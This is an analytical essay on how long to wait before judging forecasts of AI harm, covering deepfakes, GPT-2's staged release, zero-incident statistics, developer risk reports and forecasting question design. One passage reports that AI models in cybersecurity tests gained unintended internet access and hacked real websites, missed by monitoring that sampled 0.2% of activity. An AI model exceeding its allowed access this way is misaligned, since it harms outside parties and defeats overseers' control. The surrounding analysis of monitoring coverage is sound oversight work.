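The 2018 result was still good evidence against an imminent deepfake scandal, though it barely helped to distinguish a later scandal from none at all. If we add a third view, that the median wait is six months, and start with a one-third probability on each view, then after six months without a scandal "never" has 41%, the five-year view has 38%, and the six-month view has fallen to 21%.

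### The 2024 elections

By 2024, sceptics had stronger evidence than a few quiet months, because fakes had become far easier to make and many countries were voting. That summer, The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* reviewed the Taiwanese, Indian, British and French elections and found no significant political disruption from AI. The BBC had reached a similar conclusion about Britain. A report by the Abundance Institute, which tracked AI incidents during the American campaign, also found no meaningful effect by then.

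The best-known American case was a robocall that imitated Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in New Hampshire. Election officials there said it had no discernible effect on turnout, which was the highest in years. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one, since a few hundred people staying home would hardly show in a statewide total. The Daily Beast's verdict also came early, months before the US general election.

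An experiment gives another reason to doubt that deepfakes are especially dangerous. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two survey experiments with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. In one, participants saw a newsfeed that could include an invented scandal about a politician, presented as a deepfake video, audio, text or a skit by an impersonator. The deepfake video was no more deceptive than the other formats.

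If older kinds of lie generally work as well as deepfakes, waiting longer won't make deepfakes a special threat. This is a stronger argument than the absence of a scandal because it doesn't depend on the length of the window. But the researchers used 2020 technology in a survey, and they didn't test what happens when voters see fakes for months. Cheap fakes could matter because there are so many of them, even if each is no more convincing than a written lie.

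Sceptics also ask why states would have waited for AI to make fakes. The Daily Beast points out that intelligence agencies have long been able to use Photoshop and hire voice impersonators, and a writer in The New Atlantis asks why there have been so few high-profile deepfakes if the danger is so immediate. Low demand would explain this better than slow technology would, and it is a reason to expect that the predicted misuse will never happen, rather than happen later.

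The main reply is that counting successful fakes misses the damage done to real evidence. In MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves*, the researcher Henry Ajder says the "more tangible threat" is that people can dismiss real footage as fake. After Biden left the 2024 race, for example, some Republicans claimed that AI had generated a phone call he made to Kamala Harris. Walker (2026) reports the same worry about the 2026 ads in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*.

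A case like this could not have counted under Crootof's terms, because the recording is genuine. The two sides disagree about what causes the doubt. The Daily Beast blames alarm about deepfakes more than deepfakes themselves. If that is right, repeated warnings may have caused some of the harm they were meant to prevent.

### Deadlines that move

The best objection to these warnings is that people repeat them with new dates. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats to the 2026 Midterms* (2026) says that 2024 "was supposed to be" the first AI election, and then that the danger has returned for 2026. If each quiet election moves the warning to the next one, no result can refute it, because a believer can always say that only the date was wrong.

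The objection is correct about a warning with neither a probability nor a fixed date. Someone who says only that deepfakes will disrupt an election "eventually" can't be proved wrong, however many years pass without a disruption, and shouldn't get much credit if one happens in 2040.

A dated forecast, by contrast, remains a miss even if the event happens after the deadline. If a "yes" bettor in 2018 gave Crootof's event a 60% chance, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, and nothing that happened in 2026 can improve it. The parties may have agreed on rules for extending the window, or the bettor may make a new forecast with a later deadline, but a new forecast doesn't replace the old one.

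Evidence from repeated misses accumulates. Suppose a commentator gives a 60% chance that AI fakes will disrupt each of four successive elections, two years apart, and none of them is disrupted. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that record would be 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, so the misses are a serious problem for the commentator. Someone who held the five-year view would have given each election a 24% chance of disruption. Four undisrupted elections in a row would then have a probability of 33%, which is unremarkable.

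A commentator can push back a predicted date without being evasive. Suppose the event has a constant hazard and, if it ever happens, a median wait of five years. That median is still five years after five quiet years, and again after ten. But the commentator should become less confident that the event will happen at all. If they started with even odds that it would ever happen, their probability of it happening in the next five years should fall from 25% to about 17% after five quiet years and 10% after ten. A commentator who still says 25% after a quiet decade needs new evidence, such as a sharp fall in the cost of convincing fakes.

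## Claims that a released system has caused no harm

Synced (2019) reports that on 5 November 2019 OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2, a language model it had held back since February for fear of misuse. The company said at the time that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The window for such a claim ends on the day the company makes it. Whether a clean record up to then is reassuring depends on how long the system had been in use, how many people were using it and how well anyone could monitor their use.

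### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Instead of publishing everything at once, it released four versions in order of size, measured in parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). It called this a staged release. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give the timetable:

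| Version | Released in 2019 | Time in public by 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | February | About nine months |
| 355 million | May | About six months |
| 774 million | August | Two to three months |
| 1.5 billion | November | None |

The largest model was not public at any point in the period that OpenAI's finding covered. Research partners had tested it privately, which could show what the model was able to do but not how the public would use it. The case for releasing it rested partly on its similarity to the next-largest model, which had 774 million parameters. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. OpenAI said that the small gain over the 774-million-parameter model made it more inclined to release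 the largest one. That is a fair argument, but the 774-million-parameter model had itself been public for less than three months.

The finding was better supported for the smaller models. OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They saw people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no sign that anyone was writing the code. This is reasonable evidence that unskilled people weren't openly organising large campaigns with GPT-2 in its first nine months, but very weak evidence about governments and sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe. Solaiman and colleagues made this point, and OpenAI conceded in its announcement that it "cannot be aware of all threats".

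OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. By that reasoning, GPT-2's clean record was weak evidence that later models would not be misused.

An experiment from the same autumn shows what OpenAI's monitoring could miss. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (Weiss, 2019) describes how its author used the smallest GPT-2 and an old laptop to send 1,001 invented comments to a US government consultation on Medicaid, the health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. He sent them between 26 and 30 October, and they made up 55% of all the comments received. In a test, 108 people did no better than chance at telling a sample of them from the other comments.

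Weiss wasn't acting maliciously, since he was doing research and withdrew the comments. But he submitted them a week before OpenAI's statement and, according to Technology Science, published the research on 18 December, six weeks after the statement. If a lobbyist had done the same thing and kept quiet, it might never have become public.

### The rule of three

Medical researchers often have to interpret a count of zero. When a trial finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients were studied and for how long. A simple formula turns the number of patients into an upper limit on the risk. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this formula to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

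Suppose a company has supplied an AI system to n customers, and each of these deployments has the same independent chance p of causing some serious harm. The probability that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

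p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 1,000 deployments without a harm, the limit is 0.3%.

The formula assumes that any harm would have happened and come to light by the time of the count. If it might not have, n is too large. Let F(w) be the share of eventual harms that happen within a window of length w, and let d be the share of those that someone detects. Each deployment then has a chance of p × F(w) × d of producing a known harm, and the limit becomes

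p ≈ 3 / (n × F(w) × d)

Suppose the company watches each of its 1,000 deployments for 90 days, harms take a year on average to develop, and half of them are detected. With a constant hazard rate, F(w) is 1 − exp(−90/365), or about 22%. The effective n is 1,000 × 0.2185 × 0.5, which is about 109, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 2.7%. The table shows the effect of watching for longer:

| Days watched | Effective n | 95% upper limit |
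|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39 | 7.6% |
| 90 | 109 | 2.7% |
| 365 | 316 | 0.9% |
| 1,095 | 475 | 0.6% |

No amount of waiting brings the limit below 0.6%, because half of the harms never come to light.

These figures assume that the company knows the average latency, that it detects harms at once or not at all, and that slow harms are as easy to detect as fast ones. They also depend a good deal on the assumption of a constant hazard. If the average latency is still a year but the hazard rises over time (Weibull shape 2), fewer than 5% of harms would happen within 90 days, so the effective n would be 23 and the limit about 13%.

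Detection is usually the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Drug-safety analysts sometimes multiply the number of known cases by up to ten to allow for under-reporting, according to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*. Multiplying zero cases still gives zero, so any allowance for missed harms has to reduce n instead. If the company in the example detected only one harm in ten, its 1,000 deployments would count as about 22.

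The total time in use can also mislead. A thousand customers watched for 90 days and about 250 watched for a year add up to the same number of customer-days. But nobody in the larger group has used the system for six months, so that group can't reveal a harm that takes that long to appear.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using an upper limit as an estimate in further decisions, for the sake of caution, can backfire. Suppose a hospital's present software harms 1% of patients in some way, and a new AI system has a clean record with an effective n of 109, which gives an upper limit of 2.7%. A manager who treats that limit as the new system's risk will reject the system, although the true risk may be far lower.

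Winkler and colleagues prefer a Bayesian estimate that starts from existing knowledge, such as the record of similar systems. Starting from ignorance is awkward because two standard ways of expressing it, a uniform prior and a Jeffreys prior, give average risks of about 0.9% and 0.45%. Both would favour the new system, but the first is twice the second because of a choice of prior that has nothing to do with the software.

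### Deliberate misuse and independent trials

The rule of three assumes that incidents are independent, so it is most useful for accidents, such as a medical chatbot giving one patient a wrong dose. Even accidents can be linked, since a faulty update reaches every customer at once. Deliberate misuse violates the assumption more badly, because attackers look for weaknesses and copy each other.

Suppose 1,000 customers rely on the same filter to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, and a single trick would defeat it for all of them. A clean record then shows mainly that nobody has found the trick, or that whoever found it hasn't been caught. For estimating the risk from such a trick, the 1,000 deployments are closer to one trial than to 1,000, and the exact formula with n = 1 gives an upper limit of 95%.

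The risk also changes over time as attackers copy each other's methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a method for running autonomous attacks that the company first documented in November 2025, in a campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and free software reproduced much of it. A customer who had no incidents in the summer of 2025 faced fewer capable attackers then than a year later, so combining the two periods would overstate how much the record shows about the current risk.

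A judge can still use the rule as a best case. If 1,000 independent trials couldn't rule out a risk of 0.3%, 1,000 linked ones couldn't either.

### Hosted models and published weights

How long anyone can keep watching depends on how the developer released the model. A company that hosts a model runs it on computers under its control, so it can log what people do and cut off those who break its rules. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). (That is a count of rule-breaking that Anthropic noticed, and without the number of active accounts it isn't a rate.)

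The company can also change or withdraw the model, which often ends the observation early. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first widely available model of the powerful Mythos class, on 9 June 2026, and Fable 5.1 about three months later. As users move to the new version, evidence about the old one stops accumulating when slow harms would barely have begun. If a long-term user turns out to have been harmed in 2028, it will be hard to say which version caused the harm.

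Investigators can search logs for misuse only while the logs are kept. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic requires all traffic on these models to be retained for 30 days, even for businesses that had negotiated no retention. But if the company deleted a conversation after 30 days, an analyst who learned of a new attack method in September could not check whether anyone had used it in June.

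Published weights, the files that contain a model's parameters, remain usable for as long as anyone keeps a copy. OpenAI can't withdraw the copies of GPT-2 that people downloaded in 2019, and it has no logs of how people used them. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model, as Weiss did with freely available code. Observers can therefore keep looking for harms for decades, but the developer doesn't know n and will detect only a small share of the harms.

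The extra years may not make up for this. If people eventually detect 5% of the harms from 1,000 copies of a published model, the effective n never exceeds 50 and the limit never falls below 6%, compared with 2.7% after ninety days with a hosted model in the earlier example.

### Anthropic's statements about its own models

AI developers' safety statements have become more detailed since GPT-2, and Anthropic's are among the easiest to examine because the company publishes them regularly. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from February, covers catastrophic risks from all its models. Anthropic published a second risk report in August, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports the findings. The company also published a misuse report in September 2026.

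| | Misuse report, September 2026 | Risk report, February 2026 | Review of contractor chats, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | No misuse cases on Fable or Mythos models, except one of distillation | Risk of sabotage by AI "very low but not negligible" | No clearly concerning biological misuse |
| Period | December 2025 to August 2026 | Models in use by February 2026 | May 2025 to April 2026 |
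| Amount of use | Fable public for less than three months | Heavy use inside Anthropic and wide use outside | 133 million exchanges by about 50,000 people |
| Detection | Investigations by a threat intelligence team | Internal monitoring, security controls and audits of the models | An AI model read every human message, and staff read 92 transcripts |
| Further checks | Follows three similar reports in 2025 | New report promised every three to six months | Was itself a second look |

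(Distillation means using one model's answers to train another.)

Readers can easily infer too much from the misuse report's count of zero. Fable was public for only the last 12 weeks of the nine months the report covered. Until June, only selected partners had authorised access to a Mythos model, and these were companies such as Microsoft and Cisco, whose behaviour is a poor guide to that of criminals. Investigators also need time to find and confirm a case, so misuse from August had little chance of appearing in the report.

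The zero also depends on more than the model itself. According to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* (2026), Fable passes requests that it detects as high-risk to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some attackers may therefore have started on Fable and ended up on Opus, where misuse did occur. The result is modest evidence that Fable's safeguards worked in their first weeks, but little evidence about what attackers could do with the model if they got round them.

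### A verdict that Anthropic revised

The contractor review shows that a reassuring statement can overlook a source of risk. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For 11 months, a setting meant for internal use turned these filters off for the outside contractors who rate and test its models, and also excluded their conversations from monitoring. The February report, published during that time, didn't consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk.

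After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of these. Another 378 came from red-teaming, exercises in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of ambiguous conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

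This is much better evidence than a lack of news reports. Anthropic looked for attempts rather than completed harms, so it didn't have to wait years for someone to build a weapon. Its search also covered the whole period.

Finding nothing in 30 transcripts still gives an upper limit of about 10%, so up to about 35 of the 378 could have been concerning. Staff checked those transcripts least, and Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its suppliers.

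The choice of unit also affects how safe the result looks. Per exchange, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 44 million. But one person's exchanges aren't independent of each other, and the limit per person is about one in 17,000, or three of the 50,000 people. Three people would matter for a harm as severe as a biological attack. Both limits also assume that the AI search missed no cases.

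Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. But it changed its assessment of the biological risk that its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said the discovery made other unknown problems of the same kind more likely. That inference seems right, because a company that finds a gap in its monitoring has reason to think it detects less than it had assumed, and so to trust its earlier counts of zero incidents less.

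Anthropic's rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, also rose. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rated this risk "very low" in June. The later system card for Fable 5.1 rated it "low", and Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

In those tests, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that nobody at the company noticed until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes this to monitoring that sampled only 0.2% of activity in the part of the company's systems where the incidents happened. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of that size had a 0.6% chance of including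 any of the three, so finding no incidents would have been almost no evidence that none had happened.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported at the end of August that the company had expanded its monitoring to cover most other internal use of its frontier agents. A count of zero incidents should therefore carry more weight after that change than before it, and a rise in recorded incidents could just mean that the company is catching more of them.

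Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, published a letter complaining that nobody outside Anthropic can evaluate its assurance that normal safeguards would have prevented the three incidents as long as the company withholds the logs. The complaint is fair, though the public knows about most of these failures only because Anthropic disclosed them. A developer that never looked for past failures, or never reported the ones it found, could keep a "very low" rating indefinitely.

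An easy way to improve a claim that a released system has caused no harm is to state when the evidence ends. The first page of a pilot report from Anthropic (2025) gives an evidence cutoff of 20 August 2025 and a completion date of 26 October, so readers can see that the evidence ended 67 days before the company finished the report.

### The EU's duty to keep monitoring

Anthropic set its own schedule for reassessment, but the EU AI Act will require some developers to keep monitoring their systems. Under *Article 72*, providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must actively collect and analyse data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime". The monitoring plan is part of each system's technical documentation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

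The European Commission proposed postponing post-market monitoring and other duties for high-risk AI systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that has since become law. Compliance Kit's *Post-Market Monitoring Article 72* gives the proposed new date as 2 December 2027.

A lifetime duty avoids the main weakness of GPT-2's "so far", since there is no single date when a provisional finding of no harm becomes final. Harms can still go undetected, because much of the data has to come from the organisations that use the system, and the law can't make them notice a harm that builds up slowly. A system may also be withdrawn before its harms come to light. If a provider withdraws a hiring tool after two years, a rejected applicant might discover the discrimination in year four, when nobody is collecting data any more.

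The article applies to high-risk systems, so it wouldn't by itself have required OpenAI to keep watching a general-purpose text generator like GPT-2.

### The case for a short window in staged release

A short window is a poor basis for declaring a system harmless, but it can be a good basis for deciding what to do next. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in August 2019, it planned to publish the largest model within a few months and said that malicious use of the smaller one could change the plan. A clear case of misuse in September would have come in time to affect that decision, while even a perfect study finished in 2024 would have been too late.

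Stopping early loses little when harms are fast. Suppose 1% of the 1,000 deployments will cause a harm, and the company detects half of the harms that happen. If the average latency is ten days, a 90-day stage has a 99% chance of revealing at least one harm. If the average latency is a year, the chance is 66%. Extending the stage to a year would raise that 66% to 96%, but by then the company might have replaced the model, or a competitor might have released something similar. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so waiting could not have delayed the arrival of such models for long.

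*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends using the stages for independent audits as well as observation. It suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors can publish unflattering findings without fear of losing that access. It acknowledges that a staged release may not reveal every use of a model. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, whose institute also staged the release of a language model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned whether the fanfare was warranted.

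Anthropic also staged the release of its Mythos models in 2026, giving selected partners access in April and releasing a public version with extra safeguards in June. Because Anthropic hosts the models, it can still restrict or withdraw them if a slow harm appears a year after release, so the first stage only has to reveal harms that appear quickly. With GPT-2, by contrast, each stage released another set of weights that OpenAI could not recall. Evidence of misuse could have kept the largest model from the public only until its release on 5 November, and by then there was no public record of that model's use.

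## How to set a window

Anyone who sets the length of a resolution window after seeing what happened can also pick the verdict. To prevent this, the person setting the window should make six choices and publish them before the observation starts:

1. Define the harm and the starting date.
2. Estimate the latency from comparable cases.
3. Choose what share of eventual events the window should capture.
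4. Add a separate period for late reports.
5. Fix interim checkpoints.
6. State how open cases will count and when the question finally closes.

### The harm and the starting date

A stranger should be able to apply the definition years later. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, it was unclear near the deadline what counted as a restaurant, or as selling something "regularly". One candidate was a test kitchen that at first gave its cultured meat away. An arbiter had to settle the bet. Longer windows make such problems more likely, because they leave more time for cases that nobody foresaw.

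The starting date can matter as much as the deadline. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, describe an AI forecaster that had to predict whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in the week of 31 August. It found a reported high of $189.33 and gave a 98% chance of Yes, but the rules counted only prices after the prediction market on the question had opened. The AI cut its forecast to 45% after finding that rule and seeing that the market favoured No, which turned out to be the correct answer.

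For a prediction about misuse of an AI model, the window should start when likely misusers can get the model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but the first widely available model of that class came out on 9 June. A 90-day window from the announcement would have included only 27 days of public use.

### How much of the harm to capture

Latency data rarely exist for AI misuse, so a judge usually has to borrow them from something similar. For attacks on newly published software flaws, VulnCheck's lag data are the obvious choice. The table shows the share of first exploitations that a window starting at publication would have captured. The second column uses the 884 flaws that *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts for 2025.

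| Window | First half of 2026 | 2025 | First half of 2026, without flaws exploited by publication day | First half of 2026, adjusted for 20% yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 70% | 64% | 61% | 55% |
| Two years | 81% | 74% | 76% | 66% |
| Four years | 89% | 87% | 85% | 75% |

A judge who wants to capture 80% of first exploitations would choose a window of two years based on the first column, but nearly three based on the second. Longer windows also bring diminishing returns. In the first column, the second year adds 11 percentage points, while the third and fourth together add 7.5. The right share depends on the purpose, but a judge who settles for 70% should say so and shouldn't treat the other 30% as harms that never happened.

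The first column probably overstates what a short window would catch. Nearly a quarter of those flaws were exploited by the day of publication, so they don't help a judge decide how long to watch a flaw that is still unexploited. Leaving them out lowers the one-year share to 61%.

The growth effect also inflates the share of quick cases. To adjust for it, an analyst can give cases with longer lags more weight. If the number of new flaws grew by 20% a year, a case with a lag of τ years gets a weight of 1.2^τ. The last column shows the shares after weighting all 495 flaws this way, using the midpoint of each lag range and assuming an average of six years for lags above four. The one-year share drops to 55%, and a four-year window would capture only three quarters of cases. The 20% is an assumption, but adjusting for any steady growth would lower the shares.

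Epidemiologists have the same problem when they set the length of a quarantine, which is a window for symptoms to appear. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of early COVID-19 data by Overton and colleagues. The estimated average time from infection to symptoms rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after correcting for people who would fall ill later and so were still missing from the data. The estimated quarantine needed to catch 99% of cases rose from 10 days to 14.

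Charniga and colleagues recommend following people forward from infection and correcting for unfinished cases. They warn against also correcting for growth, because doing both can overcorrect. For software flaws, this means using a cohort count where the data allow it, and otherwise adjusting a period count for growth.

VulnCheck's lags include some reporting delay, which causes an error in the other direction. The choice of record matters even more. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports a median of 5.0 days from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, while VulnCheck's median is 80 days. A judge who set the window from CISA's listings but judged the prediction by VulnCheck's would stop far too soon.

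If experts disagree about the latency, a judge can choose several windows in advance. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* describes how safety experts from vaccine companies met in March 2021 to define the periods of raised risk after a COVID-19 vaccination. Companies and regulators still used noticeably different periods for the same medical events, which may have made some risks look too high or too low. Company analysts therefore repeated their calculations with shorter periods of 7 or 14 days and longer ones of 21 or 42 days. A judge of AI misuse predictions should likewise tell readers if the verdict changes between two reasonable windows.

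### Late reports, checkpoints and open cases

The reporting period starts at the deadline for the event, and a judge can base its length on past delays. The Medicare breach took 96 days to become public, and Anthropic's September 2026 report included misuse from up to nine months earlier. A year would have been enough for both, but known delays leave out cases that are still secret. If the latency estimate comes from VulnCheck's lags, it already includes part of the reporting delay, so a shorter period may be enough.

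Checkpoints should cover the same event at earlier dates where possible. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, covers the size of the largest AI training run at seven dates from 2024 to 2050. The alternative is different questions that resolve sooner, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* uses for the 2022 tournament on long-term risks. Those questions gave the 169 participants feedback within three years, but didn't settle whose long-term estimates to trust.

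At each checkpoint, the judge should list confirmed and pending cases separately. If investigators have confirmed three attacks and are still examining two, the count is between three and five. A question about "at least three attacks" can resolve Yes, while one about "at least four" stays open. The rules should also set a final date on which any case still pending counts as No, or the question could stay open indefinitely.

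### A vague question rewritten

"Will AI-enabled cyberattacks become a danger to hospitals?" has no date, and people could argue about nearly every word. Here is one way to rewrite it as three questions:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | A cyberattack makes a hospital in the United Kingdom or the United States turn away emergency patients for at least 24 hours, and an AI system found the flaw, wrote the exploit code or ran the intrusion. |
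| Starting date | The disruption must begin on or after 1 January 2027. |
| Deadlines | Question A: 31 December 2027. Question B: 31 December 2028. Question C: 31 December 2030. |
| Reporting period | Evidence counts if it becomes public within 12 months of the deadline. |
| Named source | A public statement by CISA or Britain's National Cyber Security Centre must confirm the disruption and the AI system's role. |
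| Fallback | If the relevant agency closes, stops reporting on incidents or declines to comment, a panel of three people named at the start decides, using the hospital's statements and reports from at least two security companies. |
| Edge cases | Disruption that begins before midnight on the deadline counts if it goes on to last 24 hours. Using AI only to write or translate phishing emails doesn't count. |
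| Checkpoints | The judge publishes the confirmed and pending cases every 30 June and 31 December. |
| Open cases | A case still in dispute when the reporting period ends counts as No. |
| Final closing | Question C closes on 31 December 2031. Later evidence goes in a note beside the verdict and doesn't change anyone's score. |

The deadlines come one, two and four years after the start, matching the rows of the lag table. These intervals are only a starting point, because VulnCheck's lags describe attacks on published flaws, and a new kind of attack could take longer to develop. A forecaster who answers 5%, 12% and 30% gives the judge three dates for scoring and also shows that they expect the yearly risk to rise.

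The panel resembles the "resolution council" in *AI safety forecasting questions*, which gives its best judgment when no other source can settle a question. The panel also covers cases where a source still exists but won't answer, as happened with the North Korean missile question. Without a fallback, the judge may have to annul the question, and forecasters get nothing for the time they spent on it.

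A fallback should count roughly the same things as the source it replaces. Suppose a related question used VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws and switched to CISA's if VulnCheck closed. Of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers exploit on its own decoy computers in the first half of 2026, CISA had listed only 12, so the switch could look like a sudden improvement in security. Relying on a single first-hand source would be no better, because VulnCheck found that the first reports of exploitation for 495 flaws came from 79 sources, none of which was first for more than 70.

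The hospital questions don't cover stolen patient records, power cuts or other countries. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recommends asking several precise questions when no single one captures the concern, though forecasters may skip some if there are too many.

### What long windows cost

Question C might not resolve until the end of 2031, long after hospitals must decide how much to spend on security. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* argues that forecasts are most valuable when they inform a specific decision, and that some of the most important questions about AI resolve too late to act on. A long window also gives people more time to prevent the harm after reading a warning. If hospitals read a forecast of 30% and fix their systems, a No resolution doesn't show that the forecast was too high.

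Forecasters learn by predicting, checking and adjusting, and a four-year question allows few such cycles. Many also leave. *Hurdles* describes hobbyists who drop out as their careers advance and forecasting projects that end when the person running them moves on. Those who stay may learn the wrong lesson. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one, and over those years someone who always says 0% will have a better record than someone who says 2%.

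The technology can change well before the deadline. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reviews predictions that its author made in mid-January for the rest of the year. By early March, the prediction about the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time already looked too conservative. Over four years, even the terms of a question may lose their meaning. If nearly all attackers use AI to write code by 2030, Question C will in practice cover any cyberattack that closes an emergency department for a day.

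Over a long window, a loosely worded event becomes almost certain, and the question no longer distinguishes between forecasters. Suppose one person thinks the hazard rate of "a serious AI-enabled attack" is 0.3 a year, and another thinks it is 0.6. Their forecasts for one year are 26% and 45%, but for ten years they are 95% and 99.8%. Although one rate is twice the other, both people will almost certainly look right after ten years. A higher threshold or an earlier deadline would keep their forecasts further apart.

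A longer window also includes more harm from other causes. Suppose a region has 20 hospital outages a year, and a new AI tool causes ten more, all in its first year. A one-year count shows 30 outages where 20 were expected, an increase of 50%. A four-year count shows 90 where 80 were expected, an increase of 12.5%, which chance could easily explain.

A shorter window isn't always better for identifying a cause, though. In *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators for Drug Safety*, Coste, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a method that compares a patient's medical events just after an antibiotic prescription with those at other times. Most reactions to antibiotics start quickly, so they tried cutting the window from 30 days to 15. The method then detected 79% of known side effects, up from 73%, but correctly ruled out only 61% of events that weren't known side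 effects, down from 68%. For one antibiotic, the apparent increase in the risk of a skin infection it isn't known to cause went from 7% to 46%. The shorter window also left fewer drug–event pairs with enough data to analyse (107 instead of 116), so part of the change may come from comparing different pairs.

### Short windows in tests of AI forecasters

Developers of AI forecasters have strong reasons to prefer short windows. They want to compare models before newer ones replace them, and they need many resolved questions to distinguish skill from luck.

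For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions between 27 September and 2 October 2025. The questions covered events from 15 October to 31 December, and other agents resolved them between 15 and 22 January 2026. The researchers list "timely resolution" as a primary aim and varied time horizons as a secondary one.

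The test worked well for its purpose. Stronger models scored better, and the top model came first in all 10,000 resamplings of the results. The gap of about two weeks before resolution also gave late reports some time to arrive. But 1,058 of the questions (70.6%) resolved No. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No, because such institutions work slowly. One question was whether a British sentencing bill would become law by 31 December. The answer would be No whether Parliament rejected the bill or passed it in January.

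All five combinations of models in the test gave forecasts that were too high on average, between 37% and 42%, when about 29% of the events happened. The test can't show how much of this excess came from events that will happen after the deadline and how much from events that will never happen. Bosse and colleagues could find out by extending the deadlines of the 1,058 questions and running their resolver again. Checking the questions by hand would take about 230 hours at the 13 minutes per question they report, so automation makes this kind of follow-up much more practical.

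The resolver would need to be used carefully for obscure events. It wrongly resolved a question about US sanctions because the agents treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. In a sample of 100 questions that an expert checked by hand, three needed annulling because the required data were unavailable, in one case due to a US government shutdown. If sources can fail within 11 weeks, a four-year question needs a fallback.

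Other tests have even shorter windows. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament, most about events one to eight weeks ahead. Chai and colleagues found a wait of a week or more too long, so they built a test from events due the next day, including football matches and cryptocurrency prices, with results in two to three days. Some of their training questions resolved within three to seven days, and they avoided that wait by having another AI model grade the forecaster's reasoning instead of the accuracy of its forecasts.

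ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but its rankings appear much sooner. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a new system typically enters the preliminary ranking after about ten days and the main one after 50. Several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the main ranking. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had objected earlier in the year that the resolved questions favoured short-range topics with plenty of data, while longer-range ones were still pending. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it is right about the pending questions. AI has caught up with the best human forecasters at short range, but nobody can yet know whether it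 has at ten years.

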